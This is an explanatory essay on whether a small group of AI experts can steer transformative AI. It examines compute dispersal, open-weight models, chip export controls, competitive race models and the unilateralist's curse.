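# Can a small group of experts shape transformative AI when many countries and companies develop it?

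## The question and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Companies in several countries are trying to build it, and far more firms, public agencies and individuals use the systems they produce along the way. A comparatively small group of researchers, company leaders, writers and government advisers spend their careers on where the technology is heading. The question is whether this group can deliberately change its course, or whether too many others build, sell and use it for the group's intentions to matter much.

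If experts can steer transformative AI, what happens inside laboratories and advisory panels deserves close scrutiny. Otherwise, the effort should go to the hospitals, schools, courts and water companies that will have to cope with whatever is developed. Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean, so this section defines them first.

### Transformative AI

The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it by comparison with the two revolutions. He admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a second definition that a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could, without human help, do everything that human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives the transition. Or they could perform,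 at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly. Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

Both definitions are based on effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by capability, roughly as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast. A system that sped up a few important sciences but did everything else badly could therefore count as transformative. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, first published in 2022, adds that transformative AI might arrive even if human-level AI never does.

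*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects to the definition because it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. According to Our World in Data, the researcher Ajeya Cotra quantified the definition as software that raises the growth of gross world product to 20–30% a year, which would double the world economy every two and a half to four years. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. It is best to read it literally. People call a new phone transformative in everyday speech, but here the word means change as large as everything that followed from the plough or the steam engine.

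### Developers, compute and weights

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs are good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some developers publish the figure. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that, for others, the research group Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and training time, from the cost, or from the finished model's test scores.

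California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, which must exceed 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training after the first) count towards the total, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, are "large" frontier developers and have heavier duties.

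A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model at the frontier today will have a fifth of the frontier's compute in a year and a twenty-fifth in two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. The legislators anticipated this problem and required a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The everyday sense of the term, which is the one that matters here, stays current because it includes the words "of its time".

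An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release things like code and training data on terms that allow free use, though people still disagree about how much openness the "open-source" label requires. Publishing weights is hard to undo. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it or refuse a customer, but once the company publishes the weights, it can't do either for copies on other people's machines.

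Open weights are one reason why development may be dispersed, meaning that many independent organisations in several countries can build or obtain systems of a given capability. Dispersal depends on the level of capability, because one that only a single laboratory had two years ago may now be on thousands of computers, while the newest is still at one laboratory.

### Who belongs to the expert class

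"Expert class" is shorthand for three overlapping groups. The most visible are the researchers and executives who build AI, such as Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic. The second group is intellectual communities that write about AI, such as LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for well over a decade. The third is experts who advise governments, such as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose panel of advisers were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report informs policymakers of what researchers know but makes no specific policy recommendations.

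The overlap is considerable. When Karnofsky explained in 2016 how he had formed his views on AI timelines, he named Amodei, then a fairly junior researcher, as one of three friends and technical advisers he had talked to most. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the industry reviewers of Bengio's report.

Members of this class do not all share one position. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), told readers not to be drawn in by people who argue from old LessWrong posts. He also mentioned that he had funded work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Any reasonable definition would include him in the class whose foresight he doubts. Presidents, legislators and investors are not members, no matter how much they decide. The influence in question is the kind an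 adviser has when persuading a president, which differs from the president's power to act on the advice.

### Four parts of a trajectory

"The course of AI" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into four parts. Pace is how soon systems gain a given capability. Properties are traits of the systems themselves, such as whether they follow instructions, whether they refuse dangerous requests, and whether anyone can check how they reached an answer. Access is who can get the systems, and on what terms. Use is what people do with them.

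A group may be able to influence one of these but not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called the underlying technology's progress inexorable but thought people could change the order in which things get built, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. The view on Marginal Revolution is more doubtful, but even there Cowen supported constructive work on alignment, as with improving any other technology. Such work is an attempt to change the technology's properties.

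The four parts affect one another. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, which is a decision about access, users can retrain the model and remove properties that the developer built in.

### What counts as steering

Experts plainly have some influence on AI, since some of them build it. Steering is a narrower thing, and an action has to pass three tests to count:

- It makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it.
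- The difference goes in the direction that the people acting intended.
- The difference lasts after others have responded.

An invented case shows how the tests work. In January, a laboratory called Alder finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Alder's leaders could release it at once, but they hold it back for six months and give hospitals and water companies the list of flaws so that these organisations can repair their systems first. In March, a rival called Birch releases an equivalent model.

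Alder delayed its release by six months, but the public got the capability only two months later, in March instead of January. If *d* is the length of the developer's delay and *r* is the time until a rival's equivalent appears, the public gets the capability later by the smaller of the two, min(*d*, *r*). With several rivals the formula becomes min(*d*, *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ). Only the fastest rival matters, so an extra rival can shorten the public's wait but never lengthen it. This is why it matters how many organisations can develop the capability. The formula also treats Birch's schedule as fixed, an assumption that the third test removes.

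The result is mixed on direction. Alder's leaders wanted time for repairs, and they got some. But if Birch ships with weaker safeguards than Alder would have, the first such model to reach the public is worse than it would have been without the delay. The delay has then had the opposite of its intended effect on the properties of systems.

The length of the delay also depends on how others respond. Birch's managers might see an opening and hurry, which would shrink the delay from two months to one, or they might follow Alder's example and wait, which would lengthen it. If they do neither, the difference in access is gone by March. In July Alder releases its model into a market where Birch already has the customers. The work people did during the delay can have lasting effects. Software that engineers repaired in February stays repaired, and a safety technique that Alder developed while waiting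 may spread if Birch copies it.

Alder quite possibly steered if we judge its decision as an attempt to protect hospitals and water companies, but not if we judge it as an attempt to slow AI down. The decision may not have affected the pace of development at all, because holding back a release doesn't halt research, and Alder's staff could have gone on using the unreleased model to build the next one.

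The first test is the hardest to apply to real events because nobody observes what would have happened if Alder had not waited. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison when they define marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technologies. By that measure, Alder's release adds much less risk in July than it would have in January, because Birch's model is already out.

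The second test rules out some very influential people. If an expert's warnings about a powerful technology mainly persuade investors to put a lot of money into it, the expert has changed its trajectory, perhaps permanently, but has not steered it.

### The sceptical argument

The argument that a small group of experts cannot shape transformative AI runs roughly as follows. It combines points from several writers, not all of whom accept the whole argument.

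1. Many actors, in many countries, can build the technology.
2. Competition between them overrides their individual choices. Whoever holds back loses ground to someone who doesn't.
3. Experts cannot foresee the effects of AI, or of their own interventions, well enough to choose well.
4. Experts lack reliable means of moving governments and companies.
5. So outcomes depend mainly on how society adapts, that is, on changes elsewhere that reduce the harm from AI while taking its creation and spread as given.

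The closest published match to this question is *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the policy institute RAND. Pavel, Ke and colleagues argued that data and computing power were widely available to companies large and small, and that AI lacked the chokepoints (stages of production with very few suppliers) that make it possible to control the spread of nuclear weapons. They expected regulators to remain behind because policymaking is slow and governments cannot match private salaries. They concluded that governments should aim for resilience, above all against biological threats. They still saw some room for influence, and suggested liability rules, assessment requirements and controls on the spread of certain highly capable models.

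Money alone is a strong incentive to compete. Quartz reported that Amodei, in an essay published in January 2026, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". States also compete with each other. Cowen asked whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

Cowen is also the main source for the doubt about foresight. He argued in Marginal Revolution that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea what it would bring, and that nobody can predict the medium-term results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also argued for distrusting long chains of argument, because destruction is easier to describe than the way a complicated society holds together, so people get gloomier the longer they reason about an open future. He concluded that we should "take the plunge",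 which is not quite the same as a programme of adaptation.

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation.

Steering requires both ability and knowledge. The premises about many builders, competition and unresponsive governments concern ability, and they work only together. If only a few could build the technology, they might strike a deal. If competition left room for restraint, even many builders could each hold back. If a government were responsive, it could bind all the competitors by law. The doubt about foresight concerns knowledge and is sufficient by itself, because people who cannot predict the direction of their influence cannot pass the test of intended direction. The conclusion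 about adaptation requires the further assumption that adaptation, rather than luck or the market, largely settles what experts do not.

### The opposing case

People who think experts have more influence point to who makes the decisions now. Our World in Data describes a small group of technologists at a few firms deciding how AI gets built. Even if a technology eventually spreads widely, the few organisations that build each new generation first can still shape it. Pavel and colleagues themselves granted that companies with vast computing resources led frontier work.

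On this view, competition limits those companies' choices but still leaves them some. Competing firms can differ in what they build first, how they test it and whom they sell it to, and rivals copy what works. Cowen accepted that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly. They can act on those predictions and then reassess, so steering does not require predicting what the world will be like in thirty years.

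Governments do sometimes act. Those that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit set up the assessment that Bengio and colleagues write. California legislators observed that the major developers had already begun to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. They then made such plans compulsory for large developers, as the text in AGORA shows, so a practice that began inside companies became law for their competitors too.

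On this argument, outcomes depend largely on what this small group does, and adaptation comes on top of that. This doesn't mean the rest of society should leave the decisions to them. Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) claims in its headline that "we can shape it", against technology leaders who want something else. Our World in Data likewise calls for public funding, attention and engagement, on the grounds that a small elite will otherwise decide how AI changes everyone's lives.

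## How many actors can build advanced AI

The sceptical argument assumes that many actors, in many countries, can build advanced AI. Building it involves several kinds of work, from etching chips to writing the program that lets a model send an email. The number of actors who can do each kind ranges from one company to practically anyone, so the assumption is best checked separately for each.

### The layers of production

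Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised processors called accelerators. Hardware from the American company Nvidia provides more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekanın güncel durumunu açıklayan 12 grafik*, which draws on the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics. Some of Nvidia's customers also design chips, including Google, Meta and Amazon (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). With AMD in the United States and Huawei in China, that makes about half a dozen serious designers in two countries.

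Far fewer companies can manufacture these designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come near its level. All three buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells them. Export rules keep these machines out of China, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has to work without them. Pavel and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear weapons. That claim is hard to defend for advanced chips, though it may be true of data and ordinary computers.

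The chips then go into data centres, and the United States has 5,427 of these, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to AI Index figures reported by MeriTalk (2026). Many data centres just store files and serve websites, so the count is a poor guide to who could train a frontier model. Investment is probably a better one. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, over 20 times the disclosed figure for China, though the comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. Perhaps ten companies build at the largest scale. Most are American, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the rest are mainly Chinese, such as Alibaba and Huawei. Even these companies need places to build, and *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out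 of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

At the next layer, frontier training, a small number of US and Chinese actors do most of the development, according to *AI Goes Mainstream*, the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). This worries other countries because they don't know who will own the leading systems or have access to them (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The report is the best recent assessment of this layer, and comes from a panel of experts that reviews the field every five years.

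That finding is an unquantified judgement, but counts of models are consistent with it. DonanımHaber reported that the AI Index lists 94 notable models from 2025, 87 made by companies and seven by universities, governments and others. Business Today reports 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. If the two outlets are describing the same list, all other countries together made about 14.

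However, "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team in November 2026. Adding xAI and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent in China, gives nine developers that have recently trained models at or near the frontier. A stricter count would be smaller. Zvi reported that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad capability index and scored three points lower on another, and it's not obvious that any other developer was level with those two.

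The gap between the top American and Chinese models was small in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the American model 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The report also gives the American lead as 2.7%, but that percentage isn't very meaningful because only the difference in points matters on this kind of rating scale, which is similar to the one used in chess. A 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which most people would barely notice in conversation. The gap could be larger on long programming or research tasks, which Arena's voters don't usually set.

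Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warned that a crash like the one that followed the railway boom could reduce the number of developers by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. The supply of skilled people also limits who can train a frontier model. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, other countries may find it easier to staff a serious laboratory, though they would still have to buy the chips.

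The users of open-weight models may be anywhere, but the strongest models come from a few developers, most of them Chinese. China Daily names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot in its account of the *International AI Safety Report*. Meta, which released Llama 2 for research and commercial use in 2023, is the best-known American example. The wide use of near-frontier models therefore depends on a handful of companies continuing to give them away.

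The last layer is the software that turns a model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. A program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with an action, the program performs it and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A competent programmer can write a basic version in a day, though a good one takes much more work. The number of actors who can build this software is therefore too large to count, and no country has a special position.

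An agent is only as capable as the model inside it, and most agent builders rent that model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model developer's servers. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer can then charge for use and add safeguards against misuse, which it can't do for an agent built on downloaded weights.

### Why a capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

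It may seem odd that AI can spread so quickly while the same few companies remain in front. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a small model. They write the performance *p* of an AI system as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money spent on training compute. The function *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations, and it improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and it improves as researchers find better algorithms. Together they determine what Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given sum.

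When efficiency rises, any fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors, including smaller developers, can afford existing capabilities. This is the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach capabilities that nobody has had yet. This is the performance effect.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and efficiency triples every year. The cost falls to about $33 million after one year and about $11 million after two. If efficiency instead rises sixfold every year, the cost after two years is about $2.8 million. An $11 million training run is a serious investment for a medium-sized company, while quite a few university departments could raise $2.8 million.

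Pilz and colleagues collected several estimates of how quickly AI hardware and algorithms improve, and the rates vary widely. The performance per dollar of processors used for machine learning doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Estimates for algorithms vary more. One study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% by 2019, a factor of 1.7 a year. Another, with data up to 2022, found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Two other estimates measure the fall in cost directly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for a tenth of the price.

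| Basis for the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Cost of a $100 million capability after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet estimate plus cheaper hardware | 2.4 times | $17 million | 5.2 years |
| Assumed tripling | 3 times | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 | 3.2 times | $10 million | 4 years |
| Halving every nine months plus cheaper hardware | 3.6 times | $8 million | 3.6 years |
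| Image classifier, 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 times | $7 million | 3.5 years |
| Assumed sixfold rise | 6 times | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |

Tripling fits these records fairly well, and a sixfold rise would be faster than any of them. But most of the evidence is about image classifiers, all of it is several years old, and the one figure for language models is a company's claim about its own product. Frontier developers have become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, so outsiders can't easily tell how efficient their training is. I would treat the range in the table as a rough guide to the recent past and a less reliable one to the next two years.

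The same efficiency gains also help the leader. If efficiency triples yearly, a company that still spends $100 million after two years gets what $900 million would have bought at the start. Leaders have also been raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues report an estimate that the largest investors double their spending on training compute every two years. Spending on the best-known models rose much faster, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader doubled its budget to $200 million over the two years, it would get the equivalent of $1.8 billion. A smaller company spending a steady $11 million would by then have caught up with the leader's old model, but the leader would be buying eighteen times as much effective compute as the smaller company, up from nine times.

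Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so eighteen times the compute doesn't make a model eighteen times as useful. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even a huge budget can't buy much of an advantage. As leaders approach a ceiling, the performance effect weakens, while the access effect continues to let everyone else catch up. But when only relative performance matters, a small lead can be worth a great deal. For example, a trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' may take most of the profit. Leaders can also stay dominant after losing their technical lead, for example by building a model into office software that customers don't want to leave.

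The AI100 panel thinks that building models with ever more data and compute is reaching its limits, as Constantin reported, and expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The first two should help developers with little money, if someone publishes the methods. But more reasoning time helps whoever owns the most chips, because it uses more compute for every answer. A small company with the weights of an excellent model might still be unable to afford to run it at its best.

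### How far open-weight models lag behind

Capabilities spread slowly through falling costs and much faster through open weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models generally lag by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. China Daily's summary of the *International AI Safety Report* gives a gap of less than a year in some cases.

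The gap between closed and open-weight models can be measured in months, as the time an open-weight model takes to match a level reached by the best closed model, or in test scores at a single moment. UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* cites a score gap, a lead for closed models that widened to 3.3% in 2025. The gap in scores can grow while the lag in months stays the same, for instance if all models improve faster. The lag in months is more useful here because it shows how long only a few actors have a capability.

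Both measures depend on the tests used. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. This might partly explain why the figure is higher for cyber tasks than in general, although open-weight developers may simply put less effort into cyber skills. Researchers who count from a model's release also leave out the months that a company may have used it internally.

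The access effect cannot explain a gap as short as four months. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that cost $100 million still costs about $69 million four months later, and even with a sixfold yearly gain it costs about $55 million. So the developers who publish near-frontier models must be well-funded companies, unless they save money by training on the leaders' outputs. If those few companies stopped publishing, either to earn revenue or because their governments told them to, new capabilities would spread more slowly. A small laboratory would then have to wait years for training to become affordable, although everything already published would stay in circulation.

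In the example of the two laboratories, Alder and Birch, the fastest rival determined how long Alder could keep a capability from the public. At present, every company has open-weight developers as rivals, and they are about four months behind. If a company held back a new model for a year, its capabilities would, on average, become generally available elsewhere after about four months.

Some capabilities don't follow this pattern because they never needed much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed and a millionth of the threshold in California's law on frontier models. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools of this type could help people develop weapons. Monitoring only the largest training runs would miss these tools.

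### Chokepoints and export controls

For expensive models, though, a few actors can constrain many through the hardware. A developer needs a data centre, which needs accelerators, and the accelerators come from factories that need ASML's machines. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can therefore affect every developer who depends on it, including those outside its jurisdiction. Advanced chips suit this purpose better than most goods because a frontier training run takes thousands of them and a factory to make them takes years to build. An adviser would also need to persuade only a few governments.

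The United States has used this power since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment to China, but companies soon found ways around the controls. Nvidia designed new chips, including the H800, that fell just below the limits, and it could legally sell them to Chinese customers for about a year before the US government tightened the rules to cover them. American prosecutors have since brought several cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in data centres in other countries.

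Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones has been slower. Huawei now sells its own accelerators and builds data centres around them, but its factories lack the best lithography machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a November 2026 report on one of these data centres, at Horinger, that still has China's "compute gap" in its title. Epoch AI also places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Over four years of controls may have limited China's supply of computing power, but they haven't removed China from the frontier.

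The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's R1 model, which briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. R1 is therefore better evidence that the early limits were too loose than that chip controls cannot work. R1 also reflects good engineering, which chip controls do not limit. In the equation from Pilz and colleagues, the controls act on *f*ₕ, the conversion of money into operations, but not on *f*ₐ. On the two estimates for image classification, better algorithms alone would let a developer with a fixed stock of chips train, after two years, a model that would earlier have taken roughly three to six times as many operations, so a fixed limit on chips gets weaker every year.

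The first test of steering, whether the outcome differs from what would otherwise have happened, is hard to apply here because nobody knows how capable Chinese models would be without the controls. I think the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their expenses, and that they limit how much AI a country can run more reliably than they limit the quality of its best model. They can't prevent anyone from downloading model weights that are already public, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

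### What is dispersed, and for how long

Many actors can build AI with older capabilities, and this will remain true because nobody can recall a published model and the cost of training an equivalent keeps falling. For most purposes, older capabilities include whatever the leading companies could do a year ago.

Only about nine companies in two countries make the newest general-purpose models, and arguably only two or three make the very best. They are the only ones with a given new capability for roughly four months on Epoch AI's general figure, and for up to seven months on cyber tasks. But their overall lead has lasted much longer, because the performance effect (better algorithms get more out of the same computing power) and their growing budgets keep giving them new capabilities first. That lead could end if AI reaches a ceiling on the tasks people care about, or if the companies' funding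 runs out.

The capacity to train such a model without help lies between the two. At the rates in the table, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in about three to five years, when many organisations in many countries could produce it even without published weights. Advanced chipmaking is the least dispersed. Three companies make chips near the leading edge, a single supplier provides their most important machines, and China's difficulties since 2022 suggest that a newcomer would need many years to join them.

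The number of people one must persuade to influence AI therefore depends on how new the capability is. An understanding among about nine companies, or between two governments, could cover the newest models for the months before others match them. If a capability is already in an open-weight model, everyone who has a copy would have to agree.

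## Whether competition between developers overrides individual choices

About nine companies train the newest general-purpose models, few enough for their leaders to negotiate. Sceptics doubt that negotiation or goodwill would achieve much, because they think competition determines which models are released, whatever any one leader wants.

### Competition over centuries

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes societies and follows a course largely independent of what people want. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, treated the idea more sympathetically in a 2015 paper. He discussed the argument again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

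Several different claims go by this name. One is that people build political aims into physical things, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots quickly. Another is that systems gain momentum once people have sunk money into them, like American cities designed around the car. Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, stressed that inventions have consequences nobody intended, so societies may drift. None of these claims rules out influence, and if designs carry political aims and then become hard to change, early designers have a lot of it. The claim that threatens experts' influence is about long-run trends. Over the centuries, transport got faster, buildings taller and materials more durable, even though some groups resisted the changes.

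Whether scholars see choice or necessity depends largely on the scale they study. Those who study particular inventions find engineers arguing, changing their minds and taking detours, while those who study whole civilisations find steady trends. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying water, who can explain ripples by wind and thrown stones but need the Moon to explain the tides.

Dafoe thinks military and economic competition produces the trends. A society can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains much by using it. Once one group uses it to get ahead, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe says technology opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Defeats can be rare because people anticipate them. Governments reform when they fear falling behind, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead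 of waiting for crashes.

His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. On his account, the country lost the technology for about 200 years, though some historians think this exaggerates how far Japan gave up firearms. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new leaders modernised the country as fast as they could. Britain also kept small local electricity systems, which suited its politics, until they became too expensive around the Second World War.

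These cases support the sceptics, but they also show that restraint can last a long time. Japan's lasted two centuries, helped by the sea around it. Competition limited how long the choice could last, and the importance of such a limit for AI depends on whether it is months or decades. Dafoe himself said that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although governments still respond to claims about national security. He joined DeepMind to advise its leaders because he believes a great deal depends on which individuals are present at pivotal moments.

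In his handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe applied the argument to AI. A race for advanced AI can push developers to cut corners on safety, and competition can erode anything else that puts them at a disadvantage, such as privacy or equality. Global institutions could in principle prevent this, but he expected great-power rivalry to make it very difficult.

### A model of a race

The account of centuries doesn't cover how much safety a developer would give up, or how that depends on the number of rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses this with a model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest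 score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions advances a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 6, dropping all precautions advances it a sixth as much as that.

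Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

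*s* = µ/(*en*)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and there is no disaster. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity between nine teams does as much good as halving their number.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk that the second-place team has nothing to gain by challenging it. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. The table applies the formulas to three different numbers of teams, with *e* = 0.5.

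| What teams know | µ | Disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams | With 9 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 72% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8% | 19% | 30% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Knowing about capabilities also raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to having no such information, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish test scores and try each other's products, so they are probably closer to the case where every team knows every team's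 capability.

The model can also show how much difference one cautious company makes, which Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team publicly binds itself to complete safety, its rival can win while taking fewer risks, so the rival's best safety level rises to about 0.82 and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The committed team also gains, because its chance of winning without a disaster rises from a quarter to a third. But once the rival has raised its safety level, the committed team could do better by secretly cutting its precautions, so the effect depends on whether the rival can trust the promise.

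With nine teams, the same promise lowers the chance of disaster only from 89% to about 88%, because the other eight teams are still racing each other. The sceptics' claim is therefore much stronger for nine companies than for two.

Competition in the model is fiercer than it has been in AI so far. Only one team can win, whereas real companies sell similar AI systems at the same time, and one that finishes second still has a business. The teams also all agree on how dangerous low safety is, but real developers don't. Still, there are signs of the behaviour the model predicts. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, cite Google's statement, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in developing language models.

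### When everyone means well

Teams in the race model cut corners because they want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that even people who care only about the common good would go ahead too often if each acted on their own judgement. Any one of them can act alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking a few would do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

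An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a mathematical model in which each person estimates an action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly act about 16% of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

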